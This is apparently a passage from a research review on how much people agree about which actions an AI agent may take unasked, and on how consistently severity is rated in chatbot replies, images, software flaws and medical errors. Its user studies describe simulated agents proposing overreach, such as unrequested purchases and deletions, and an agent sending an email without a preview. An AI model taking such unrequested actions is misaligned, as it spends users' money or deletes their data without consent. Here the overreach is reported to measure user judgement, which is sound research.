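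Waghmare and Sufi originally proposed an agreement study with three people but did not carry it out. They say a proper study would have to decide in advance which effects count, give raters enough evidence about each tool, and collect their ratings before any discussion.

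## How far do users agree on what an agent may do without asking?

Unlike trained annotators, who follow a codebook, users decide about their own money, messages and files without being told how cautious to be. In a user study by Yan, 12 of 34 people let an assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that they hadn't asked it to touch, and the other 22 refused. People split about as evenly on most of the other unrequested actions in the study.

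### A simulated day with 18 actions

The study covers 113 US adults who work outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of sorting the inbox and calendar in the morning, getting to the airport in the afternoon and finishing the trip plans in the evening. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven served the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. The screen showed the amount, recipient or data involved, but didn't mark any action as required or as overreach.

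Participants used one of three permission designs:

- **Approval of every action (34 people).** The person allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review (44 people).** A language model let eight required actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the person.
- **User-written rules (35 people).** Before the day began, the person chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

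In the first two designs, every participant saw every overreach action, so the approval rates give a measure of disagreement. If a share p of people approve an action, two people chosen at random will give different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability has a maximum of 50%, when opinion is evenly split.

| Overreach action | Approved (every action shown) | Chance two people differ | Approved (automated review) | Chance two people differ |
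|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 21% | 84.1% | 27% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 46% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 46% | 36.4% | 46% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 46% | 40.9% | 48% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 46% | 43.2% | 49% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 44% | 38.6% | 47% |
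| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 33% | 29.5% | 42% |

Two people chosen at random would disagree about the timesheet almost half the time. This estimate is rough because it comes from only 34 people. The approval rate in a larger group could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 52%, which would put the chance of disagreement between 34% and 50%.

The 34 people mostly agreed that the assistant should do what the task required, approving those actions 94.1% of the time, but they disagreed about the seven extra actions. Fleiss' kappa for those seven is about 0.14, and almost all of that comes from the airport call. Without the call, kappa is about zero, so knowing which of the other six actions the assistant had proposed would hardly help anyone predict whether a particular person would approve it. Over the whole day, including the required actions, kappa would be at least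 0.4.

The airport call also went beyond the task, but most people welcomed it. A system that blocked every such action would have annoyed nearly nine in ten of these users at least once.

Four of the actions have the same approval rate, 12 people out of 34. If the same 12 people approved all four, the disagreement is mostly level noise, but if a different group of 12 approved each action, it is mostly pattern noise. The totals don't identify who approved each action, but the individual records Yan released could.

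### Most people wrote "ask"

When users set their own rules, they mostly chose "ask", which made up 114 of the 140 rules. Another 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. The group was more divided on private information, where 23 people chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and two chose "do it automatically".

An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so people who agree on the rule can still disagree about the action. Of the 35 people, 31 wrote "ask" for spending money, but when the lounge pass came up, 19 of the 31 bought it and 12 refused.

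*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found a similar preference when it studied where to place confirmations in a long task. Of its 48 participants, 39 preferred to confirm at intermediate points, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Participants expected easier tasks to need fewer confirmations, but this doesn't show how far they would agree on which tasks are easy.

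In Yan's study, the rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in the rules group, users had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

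The rules reduced approval requests from 18 to an average of 10.9. But people who used rules still spent 129 seconds on permissions, including writing the rules, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved everything. That difference could be due to chance. The rules would probably save time over a longer period, because people write them only once.

It isn't clear why people who had written rules then approved more, and Yan didn't ask participants why they approved an action. Those who wrote "never" for a category saw none of its requests, so the people who did see them were probably more permissive than average. This can't explain the whole gap, because even with automatically blocked actions included in the total, 60% of overreach actions ran in the rules group, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Late in recruitment, Yan added participants to the rules group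 alone, which could have made the groups less comparable, but the gap was 25 points among those recruited earlier. Participants in all three designs reported feeling highly in control, so their own impressions would not have revealed the weaker protection.

### Stated preferences and later approvals

Before the simulated day, every participant answered eight questions about what an assistant should do, two for each of four categories. The 35 people who went on to write rules gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of 140 cases. These answers aren't necessarily inconsistent, because in three of the four categories Yan had paired something the user wanted with something the user hadn't asked for. For spending, one example was a small fee needed to finish an errand the user had requested, and the other was an optional add-on the assistant chose itself. It is sensible to allow the fee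 and forbid the add-on, but a single rule for "spending money" can't do both. In 53 of the 66 cases, the person wrote "ask" as the rule for that category.

Surprisingly, people who gave the same firm answer to both examples in a category chose it as the rule for the whole category only about half the time. In 22 cases, someone answered "do it automatically" to both examples or "never" to both. In 11 of these, they chose the matching rule, and in ten they chose "ask".

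Some people also approved kinds of actions they had earlier ruled out. The "ask" rules sent 56 overreach actions to users who had answered "never" to the corresponding example. The users approved 24 of them (43%), and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one.

This resembles occasion noise, but the items weren't quite the same. The earlier question described the assistant looking through financial accounts "which you didn't ask it to open", while the later request mentioned only reading recent bank transactions. Some participants may have changed their minds once they saw a purpose for the action, and others may not have noticed that it went beyond the task. Yan's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

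Participants also had nothing real at stake. A session lasted about 11 minutes, and nobody actually lost a timesheet or paid for a lounge pass. People might refuse more often when their own money is at risk, or approve more often when they are busy and the assistant is usually right.

### Where software developers set limits

People who use agents at work have more experience with approval requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. They put the questions about permissions only to the 107 who had noticed an agent asking for permission.

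Nearly all of the 107 (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. They agreed much less about what an agent should never have:

| Permission | Would never grant it | Chance two people differ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | 61.7% | 47% |
| Email or other personal information | 58.9% | 48% |
| Full administrator control ("root" or "sudo") | 56.1% | 49% |
| Deleting files | 23.4% | 36% |

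These practitioners largely agree that reading is safer than other actions, but not on which actions to forbid. An agent with one built-in list of forbidden actions would therefore be too strict for many of them and too lenient for many others.

The percentages don't directly show what users would decide. Someone who didn't select "never" for deletion might still refuse nearly every deletion, and 69.2% said they were less likely to grant deletion than other permissions. Respondents also had to imagine what the agent would delete. One interviewee, who relies on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable, described an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive. Someone thinking of a backed-up temporary file and someone thinking of the whole drive could answer differently even if they agreed about both cases.

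Practitioners also differ in how carefully they review approval requests. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. One interviewee described approving without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than what the person wants. Their respondents came from professional contacts, social media and online communities, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented.

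### Different limits for the same shopper

Some of the disagreement in Yan's study could come from differences in people's circumstances, such as how much $25 matters to them. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) reduced this source of variation by having annotators play the part of a described shopper. Each case came with a card showing the shopper's history, the current request, the product information, the return policy, the price compared with the shopper's limit, and whether the item was in stock. Fifteen annotators chose the furthest an agent should go, from "don't buy" through "confirm first" to "buy automatically". One annotator labelled all 270 cases and the others labelled 60 each.

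Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, was only about 0.25. It was slightly higher, about 0.30, when annotators compared two cases and chose the one that needed more caution. Even when everything favoured the purchase, with the product well matched, the price normal and the buyer free to return it, annotators gave 26 labels of "buy automatically", 33 of "confirm first" and four of "don't buy". Two labels drawn at random from these would differ about 55% of the time.

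The annotators agreed most on reversibility and least on price and on how well the product suited the shopper. In the phone-app study by Zhang and colleagues, reversibility was among the questions with the least agreement. The two studies probably differ because the shopping card stated the return policy, so nobody had to work out whether the purchase could be undone. Stating the price limit did not produce similar agreement. A limit establishes what the shopper is willing to pay, but people still differ on how much of that an agent may spend without checking.

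Two of the fifteen annotators were among the paper's authors, but excluding them changed agreement little. Shimizu and colleagues didn't show anyone the same case twice, so some of the variation may be occasion noise, meaning that the same person might answer differently at another time. Some of the variation is stable, however, since a person's other labels help predict their answer to a new case.

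People could also be more relaxed about spending when role-playing than with their own money. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% said they would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself.

### Averages across 45 everyday tasks

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. They wrote 45 tasks in nine areas of life and gave each person one task from each area, which produced 2,601 ratings. For each task, people imagined an AI system that could do all of it and said how much of the task they would want it to do.

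The answers covered the whole scale, with 16.0% choosing "none", 17.7% "a little", 25.6% "a moderate amount", 25.8% "a lot" and 15.0% "the entire amount". On a scale from 0 for none to 4 for everything, the average answer ranged from 1.51 for mental health and emotional support to 2.40 for travel.

These averages leave out most of the variation in the answers. In personal finance, the average was 2.07, close to "a moderate amount", but 18.7% of answers were "none" and 17.0% were "the entire amount". Even in mental health, where 31.8% wanted no AI involvement, 10.0% wanted the AI to do everything. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that area of life accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the ratings.

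The other 96% includes differences between tasks as well as disagreement between people. Each area contained five quite different tasks. Personal finance, for example, included both analysing financial statements and cancelling unused subscriptions. Wheeler and colleagues had fewer than 60 ratings per task on average, so they didn't compare individual tasks. Still, "people are comfortable delegating travel" would be a poor basis for deciding what an agent may do for any particular traveller.

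People who wanted some AI involvement also described, in their own words, how the system should do the task. Only 8.8% of the usable answers included an explicit request to review, approve or override what the AI did. In Yan's study, by contrast, 81% of rules were "ask". The tasks and people differ, but the format of the question probably matters too. "Ask me first" is easy to choose when it is listed between "do it automatically" and "never", but people may not think of it when they start with an empty text box. A survey could therefore make users seem more cautious, and more in agreement, by offering that option.

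### An email and a high-stakes check

In most of these studies, people judged descriptions of actions, but in *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer-science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each of five tasks, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The table gives the average ratings, with standard deviations in brackets.

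| Task | Stakes assigned by the researchers | Wanted it to ask first | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 2.85 (1.27) | 3.90 (0.72) |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 4.65 (0.81) | 3.10 (0.91) |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 2.50 (1.47) | 3.95 (0.83) |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 2.55 (1.39) | 3.85 (1.14) |
| Check which assignment file to submit | High | 2.40 (1.39) | 3.80 (0.70) |

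The students agreed unusually strongly about the email. Only one set of 20 ratings fits its average and standard deviation: sixteen students gave a 5, two gave a 4, one gave a 3 and one gave a 2. They disagreed widely about the other tasks. The submission check had an average of 2.40 and a standard deviation of 1.39, so a typical rating could be as low as 1 or nearly as high as 4.

The students also ranked the five tasks differently. Pochampally and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.44 for wanting to be asked and 0.20 for trust, on a scale from 0, when people's rankings have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. With 20 students, these values correspond to average rank correlations between two students of about 0.41 and 0.16. Much of the agreement came from the email task, since the averages for the other four tasks are close together.

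Pochampally and colleagues suggest that irreversibility and visibility to outsiders matter more than high stakes alone. The email was only a moderate-stakes task, but it reached another person and couldn't be unsent. However, the researchers classify the submission check as irreversible too, which weakens the comparison. The clearer difference is that the agent sent the email itself, while in the submission check it only identified a file, which the student could verify before submitting anything. Submitting the wrong assignment would be serious, but reading a folder and recommending a file is not a high-stakes action. The students may have been rating the agent's step rather than the importance of the whole task.

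The version of OpenClaw in the study sent the email without showing a preview, and all 20 students mentioned this when describing what was confusing or risky. Their ratings are therefore partly a reaction to what had just happened. One student said they had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for review. All the students did the tasks in the same order, which could also have affected the results. Pochampally and colleagues say separating the causes would require a study that varies reversibility and outside visibility independently.

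### Permission and severity

People can allow or refuse an action for reasons that have little to do with how bad a mistake would be, so their permission decisions don't form a reliable severity scale from "do it automatically" to "never".

Trust is the strongest of these factors in Wheeler and colleagues' survey. After adjustment for other factors, people wanted about half a point more automation for each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale. They also wanted more automation if they expected to save money or had used AI for the task before, and less if they worried that their life would become less fulfilling. Someone who enjoys writing may want to write a short story themselves, even though a bad draft from an agent would do no harm.

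Wheeler and colleagues also asked how much each task affected people's own long-term well-being or identity, and the well-being of people they cared about. These were the survey's closest questions to severity, but neither predicted how much people would delegate once the analysis controlled for the other factors. The questions measure how important a task is, not how much damage a mistake could do, so severity could still affect delegation. But the result is a good reason not to infer severity from willingness to delegate.

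Users also consider whether an action fits the task. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that didn't match what they had asked the agent to do. But people can misjudge the fit, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 203 people what data a future assistant could share and checked whether they understood what each task needed. When people wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time, although the data was no less sensitive. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which uses the same responses to test how well language models simulate people's privacy choices, notes that everyone agreed on few of the requests.

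Two people can therefore give the same answer about permission for different reasons. One refuses the $25 lounge pass because they think it is a waste of money, while the other would have liked the pass but objects to an assistant spending money without asking. People can also agree about how serious a mistake would be and still make different decisions. Both may think that losing a work timesheet would be serious, but only one trusts the agent to have picked the right file.

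A 46% chance of disagreeing about the timesheet therefore doesn't show how far people disagree about the harm. People might rate the harm similarly but decide differently, mainly because some trust the agent more than others do, or they might rate it differently and all still choose "ask". To find out, a study would need to ask the same people both how bad an action would be if it turned out to be a mistake and whether they would let the agent take it.

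## How consistent are severity ratings of AI outputs, software flaws and medical errors?

Egelman and Wagner (2012), in *I've Got 99 Problems, But Vibration Ain't One*, surveyed 3,115 smartphone users about 99 risks connected with 54 things an app may be able to do. Participants rated how upset they would be if a given risk occurred, which is a separate question from whether they would allow it. Such a rating is close to a severity rating for an AI agent's mistake. Another 41 users discussed the risks in their own words, and said the lowest-ranked ones were merely annoying but that they might seek legal or financial retribution for the highest-ranked.

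The survey informed an early design for impact-based oversight. *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) proposed that a phone should grant a permission automatically if the user can easily undo the action, or if abuse of the permission would only be annoying. It proposed surveying users to determine which abuses are only annoying. Of 83 permissions, 55% qualified for automatic approval. Another 23% could be granted through the app's normal screens, for example when the user picks a photo to share. The remaining permissions needed a pop-up request (16%) or a warning at installation (6%).

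This ranking, like the averages in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, doesn't show how much individuals agree. Studies of AI outputs and software flaws have measured differences between individuals.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies that language models had written to invented messages about mental health. Each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight aspects, including how severe any harm could be and how likely it was. They had a written description of every score, and had practised and discussed their differences in a 90-minute session beforehand.

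The raters still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, was 0.19 for severity and 0.16 for likelihood. Krippendorff's alpha for severity was about zero, which means agreement was no better than chance.

These coefficients make the disagreement look larger than it is in points. The psychiatrists' average severity scores were 4.32, 3.94 and 4.73, so most scores were near the top of the scale. When scores cluster like this, the coefficient can be low even if the raters are usually close, just as kappa can be low when nearly every label is the same. The three scores for a reply were typically about half a point from their average.

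It isn't clear whether the psychiatrist with the 4.73 average saw the least harm or the most. The printed scale gives a 5 to replies with no foreseeable harm, but Jafari and colleagues interpret high scores as meaning more harm when they discuss the results.

Across all eight aspects, the first psychiatrist scored higher than the third in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. Level noise alone doesn't explain this difference, because the third psychiatrist gave the lowest scores for empathy but the highest for severity. Adding a fixed number of points to all of that psychiatrist's scores would make some of the disagreements worse, so any correction would have to be made separately for each question.

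The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether replies were clear about the limits of an AI system. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that the first gave a 4. In interviews, the third said that to score high, a reply had to state explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. The first required only that a reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

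Jafari and colleagues conclude that differences like this come from coherent clinical philosophies, so more training wouldn't remove them. This is partly convincing, because the psychiatrists do disagree about what a chatbot owes its users. But they would probably agree on whether a particular reply says it is from an AI, and asking that separately would show how much of the gap comes from the scale's wording. The study also can't show how stable each psychiatrist's views are, because nobody rated the same reply twice.

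### Severity and likelihood together

The psychiatrists' scores for severity and likelihood correlated at 0.914, so either score accounts for about 84% of the variation in the other. Jafari and colleagues take this as evidence that the psychiatrists formed one overall impression of risk and used it to answer both questions.

The scale may explain some of the correlation. A harmless reply gets a 5 for both severity and likelihood because it contains nothing harmful to act on. If many replies were harmless, the two scores would be strongly correlated even if the psychiatrists carefully distinguished severity from likelihood in the rest. A better test would exclude the harmless replies before comparing the two scores.

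The severity scale also includes reversibility. Its worst score is for death or irreversible harm, and its middle score is for harm that is "reversible or limited". A rater who thinks a reply could cause serious but temporary harm has no obvious score to choose.

Experts disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues call this a paradox, since experts should be most careful when the stakes are high. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.14 of a point averaged over all eight aspects, so it isn't strong evidence that people generally agree less about more serious harm.

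Averaging more raters would produce a much steadier score without making any two of them agree. If ρ is the intraclass correlation for a single rater, the reliability of an average over k raters is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.186, the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.41. The average of 100 would reach 0.96 if they differed in the same way as these three. A survey of thousands of phone users can therefore rank risks reliably even if it predicts any one user's reaction poorly.

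### What raters count as harm in an image

Safety ratings of AI-generated images raise the different problem of whether each step up a scale means more harm. A 2021 paper by Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues examined how people in different countries perceive the severity of harmful online content. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) cite it in *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* to support measuring how severe a harm is, not only whether it is present.

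Researchers compared two sets of ratings of images and the prompts that produced them. Members of the public from different demographic groups scored each image from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Five experts labelled the same images safe or unsafe using detailed guidelines. On average, 4.09 of the five experts chose the same label, so two experts picked at random would agree on between 64% and 73% of the images, even with only two labels to choose from.

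If the public's scores match experts' judgments of severity, experts should label images scored 3 unsafe more often than images scored 1. Mishra and colleagues found that this didn't hold equally for all groups. Among East Asian raters, the share of images that experts called unsafe did not rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. East Asian and Latinx raters still separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups did. For the public as a whole, scores matched the experts' judgments less closely on bias than on sexual or violent content.

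The experts' guidelines may leave out harms that some people care about, so these results don't show that any group rates badly. They do show that relying on the middle of a scale is risky. If a 3 isn't reliably worse than a 1, an approval threshold of 2 will stop some actions and pass others for no good reason, even if the same raters would agree about the extreme cases. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of rank agreement, largely did not detect this problem.

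Wang, Díaz and colleagues looked at the reasons behind such ratings in *Just a Strange Pic*. They recruited 637 annotators, who each rated about 50 of 1,000 images and their prompts, and analysed 5,372 comments. Some annotators judged the prompt as well as the image, although the instructions told them to prioritise the image. One wrote, "The prompt was racist, the generated email not so much". Others treated a distorted face as a sign of pain, or reacted to red paint because it looked like blood. A third of the annotators left no comments, so the comments show that these reasons exist but not how common they are.

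The annotators also rated both how harmful they found the image themselves and how harmful they thought others would find it. On a scale from 0 to 4, every group gave higher scores for others. The gap ranged from 0.14 of a point among Black annotators to 0.39 among Latinx annotators. If the question is only "how harmful is this?", each person has to decide whose harm to count, so people who see the image in the same way could give scores that differ by this much.

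The study doesn't settle whether people agree more about harm to themselves or harm to others. Wang and colleagues write that annotators were more consistent about harm to themselves, but their agreement score was higher for harm to others (0.658) than for harm to self (0.568).

### Eight questions about a software flaw

Security teams use severity ratings to decide which software flaws to fix first. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which an evaluator answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether the attack requires action by someone other than the attacker. A formula then turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Different evaluators are supposed to reach the same score for the same flaw.

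Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four software flaws each. Their analysis focused on three questions that experienced evaluators had called troublesome, so the results probably overstate disagreement about CVSS as a whole.

| Question | Flaw | Answers | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone other than the attacker take part? | Harmful code in a link that the victim clicks | 76% yes | 0.25 |
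| Must someone other than the attacker take part? | Harmful code stored on a web page | 58% yes | 0.02 |
| Where can the attack come from? | Flaw in the Chrome browser | About 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Where can the attack come from? | Flaw in a PDF reader | About 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| Where can the attack come from? | Interception of messages | About 60% network, nearly 30% neighbouring network | 0.75 |
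| Can the damage spread beyond the flawed component? | Five different flaws | About 60% no, 40% yes | 0.04 to 0.08 |

Finn's coefficient compares the spread of the answers with the spread expected if everyone picked an option at random. It is much higher for the interception flaw than for the PDF flaw, although opinion was divided in a similar way on both. This is because the coefficient treats the options as points on a line, where "network" is next to "neighbouring network" but two steps from "local".

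Evaluators agreed least on whether damage can spread, called Scope in CVSS. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses". Two evaluators picked at random would give different answers about 48% of the time.

Disagreement on one or two questions can change how urgently a team treats a flaw. The table below applies the CVSS formula to a typical case of harmful code on a web page. The other six answers stay the same.

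| | Damage stays within the component | Damage can spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone else must take part** | 5.4 (medium) | 6.1 (medium) |
| **Nobody else needs to** | 6.5 (medium) | 7.2 (high) |

Under the official guidance, the flaw scores 6.1 because the victim takes part by visiting the page and the damage can spread. An evaluator who agrees that the damage can spread but doesn't count visiting a page as taking part would score it 7.2, and a team that fixes "high" flaws first would then fix it sooner. If evaluators' answers to these two questions were unrelated, about one in six would score it 7.2, based on the survey's proportions.

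### The same evaluators nine months later

Few studies of severity measure occasion noise, the variation in one person's ratings of the same item at different times. Wunder and colleagues invited participants back after nine months. The 59 who returned each rescored two software flaws from the first survey, mixed with two that were new to them. Of these participants, 68% gave at least one of the repeated flaws a different severity level (none, low, medium, high or critical) than before.

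| Flaw | People | Same level | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful code stored on a web page | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its software version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Flaw in a PDF reader | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protection for a cookie | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |

Altogether, people changed the level in 51 of 118 cases, or 43%. They moved up 27 times and down 24 times, so the group hadn't simply become stricter. Some changes may have been small, since a score that rises from 6.9 to 7.0 moves from medium to high. Even so, much of the apparent disagreement between evaluators would probably appear if the same evaluator rated the same cases twice.

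The figures describe individuals scoring alone, but more than half of the participants said that colleagues always or often review their scores, and only 6% said that nobody ever does. A company's final scores may therefore be more consistent than these individual scores, although two companies could still settle on different interpretations.

### Harm scales for medical errors

Hospitals usually grade an error by what happened to the patient. The harm scale of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) runs from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. Another widely used index, for medication errors, has nine categories, from circumstances that could lead to an error to errors that may have contributed to a death.

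Grading by outcome removes much of the guesswork, but it makes the grade depend on luck. Suppose a doctor prescribes ten times the intended dose. The error is near the bottom of the medication index if a nurse notices before giving the drug, since it never reached the patient, but at the top if nobody notices and the patient dies. Two reviewers who know the outcome could easily agree on the grade in either case without agreeing on how dangerous the prescription was when the doctor wrote it.

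The person approving an agent's action has to judge how much harm it could cause before the agent acts. High agreement on a scale of actual harm would therefore be weak evidence that people can agree about a proposed action.

Clinicians find it harder to diagnose patients or predict what will happen to them. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the main US manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which agreement between clinicians (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. They also cite an analysis of suicide risk assessment in which clinical judgement predicted outcomes only slightly better than chance. Training and direct contact with a patient therefore don't guarantee consistent or accurate judgements, though neither finding concerns medical errors.

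### What helps raters agree

None of these studies of AI outputs and software flaws randomly assigned people to rate severity with or without training or examples, so the evidence on what makes ratings more consistent is mostly indirect.

Training and written descriptions are not enough to make ratings consistent. The psychiatrists had both, although they might have agreed even less without them. Among the CVSS users, neither years of experience nor attending a training course made a measurable difference to how often people gave the officially correct answers. But only 11 of the 196 had attended the course for the current version, too few to show much about its effect.

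Consulting the instructions while scoring looks more promising. CVSS users who did this gave more correct answers, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. Only about a quarter of participants used the official guidance during their work, which is spread over three documents, and roughly 30% had never read it. Careful people may be more likely to check the guidance, so checking it may not be what made their answers more accurate, but putting the relevant rule next to each question would be easy to try.

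Splitting severity into factual questions can help raters agree if the questions are concrete. Yan's annotators agreed well on whether a tool can delete or send things. But the CVSS results show that a question can sound factual and still be ambiguous. Most evaluators agreed that clicking a harmful link counts as taking part in an attack, but they were divided on whether visiting an infected page does. They agreed much more on this question when the victim's action was obvious.

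Some people also choose answers to the factual questions that produce the score they already have in mind. One CVSS user thought a flaw deserved a low score, so they "arbitrarily" answered that the attacker would need physical access. If many raters do this, the separate answers are not independent evidence about severity, and the formula only makes an overall impression look more precise.

Raters also need context, particularly to judge consequences. Wunder and colleagues' detailed analysis excluded three CVSS questions about the damage a flaw could do because the answers depend so much on the system. Participants complained 67 times that they lacked the context to answer these questions, compared with 20 times for the three questions the study examined. One of the psychiatrists had a similar difficulty with the chatbot replies, saying "I might imagine a different person than you do". In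 Shimizu and colleagues' shopping study, stating the return policy probably helped annotators by giving them such context.

Discussion can produce complete agreement that is hard to interpret. Two researchers in the CVSS study first categorised participants' comments separately, reaching a kappa above 0.75 for 11 of their 21 categories. They then discussed the remaining differences until they had resolved them all. This is a reasonable way to prepare data, and they reported the earlier figures too. If they had reported only the final agreement, readers couldn't have told whether the categories were clear or one researcher had given in to the other.

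### Agreement from an AI suggestion

Showing raters a suggested answer can also make them agree more. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026) tested this with 18 people who divided surveillance-style videos into events and labelled each event normal or abnormal. Each person annotated five videos without AI suggestions and five with them.

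With suggestions, people took 23% less time, and agreement between pairs of annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But their agreement with the combined human answer for each video barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.64. That combined answer was a summary of the annotators' own answers, so it was not an independent check on them.

The annotators left only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged and reversed the normal or abnormal label on 32%, so they didn't accept the suggestions blindly. The clearest effect was on when events started and ended, while the variety of labels hardly changed. This is fairly reassuring, but the annotators never deleted a suggested segment, so the AI system may still have influenced which events they considered.

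Suggested answers could influence severity ratings more than video annotations. A video annotator can see where an event ends, but someone who reads "suggested severity: 4" may have nothing to compare it with. If 50 people accept whatever rating the system suggests, they will agree perfectly whether it suggests 4 or 2. To measure how much people agree, a study has to collect their ratings before showing them a suggestion.

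### Consistent answers can still be wrong

A shared convention can have the same effect without any AI involvement. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 participants what the CVSS question about "availability" covers. Under the official rules, it covers whether the software keeps working, not whether its data can be reached. Only 74 chose the official answer, while 112 included access to the data. Teaching everyone either the official rule or the majority's interpretation would make scores more consistent, but it wouldn't show which definition better reflects the damage a flaw does.

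Even if evaluators agreed on all eight answers, the CVSS score could still be a poor measure of severity. Wunder and colleagues cite criticisms that the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification and that CVSS doesn't account for consequences to human life, which matters for flaws in medical devices.

Testing whether severity ratings are valid requires evidence other than the ratings themselves. For agent actions, researchers could record what happened after real mistakes, including how long the repair took, how much it cost and what the affected people said about it. They could then check whether actions with higher ratings led to worse results. This would work better for lost money and files than for embarrassment or a damaged friendship, where the harm depends partly on how people feel.

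### From these fields to agent actions

Agreement coefficients from these fields, such as the intraclass correlation of 0.19 for three psychiatrists rating chatbot replies, don't estimate how closely people would agree about agent actions such as deleting files. A chatbot reply does harm mainly if someone acts on it, so the psychiatrists had to imagine both the reader and what the reader would do. An agent's deletion takes effect directly, and people can often test whether it can be undone. Some agent actions should therefore be easier to rate than advice to a person in distress.

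Other agent actions may be harder to rate than software flaws. The main CVSS score is meant to be the same for every organisation, while the harm from deleting a file depends on what was in it and who needed it. Security professionals also spend about five minutes rating a typical flaw, far longer than a user is likely to spend on an approval request.

The sources of confusion are more likely to carry over to ratings of agent actions. Raters could also confuse severity with likelihood, or differ on whether to count harm to the user or to others. A study could reduce this confusion by asking first whether a mistake would do any harm, then how bad it would be for the user and, separately, for anyone else. The description of each action would need to mention backups, recipients and amounts of money, since raters will otherwise make different assumptions about them.

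Such a study should also show some actions to the same people twice, several weeks apart. If raters changed their answers as often as the CVSS users did, it would be a mistake to treat each person's first answer as a settled preference.

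## Why do people see the same risk differently?

Two people who rate the same agent action 3 and 8 out of 10 may be assuming different facts, caring about different things, or using the numbers differently. Three invented examples illustrate these differences.

An agent proposes to send a draft newsletter to a mailing list called "Group 2". Ines thinks the list contains five colleagues and rates the action 2, while Omar thinks it contains 5,000 customers and rates it 8. Their ratings differ because they assume different facts, and would probably be closer if the request included the number of recipients.

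The agent then proposes to put a colleague's sick-leave dates in the team calendar. Ines and Omar both know who will see the dates. Omar cares most about the colleague's privacy, and Ines about the people who have to plan around the absence. More information wouldn't change their ratings much, because they have different values.

People can agree about how serious a risk is but rate it differently because they use the scale differently. For example, an agent proposes to buy $40 of printer paper that the shop won't take back. Ines and Omar both think a mistake here would be worse than a badly timed meeting but less serious than a missed rent payment. Ines rates it 2 because a 10 for her means bankruptcy, while Omar rates it 6 because a 10 for him means missing the rent.

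Most research on why people see risks differently concerns technologies and other hazards, not agent actions. Researchers first asked which qualities of a hazard people care about.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

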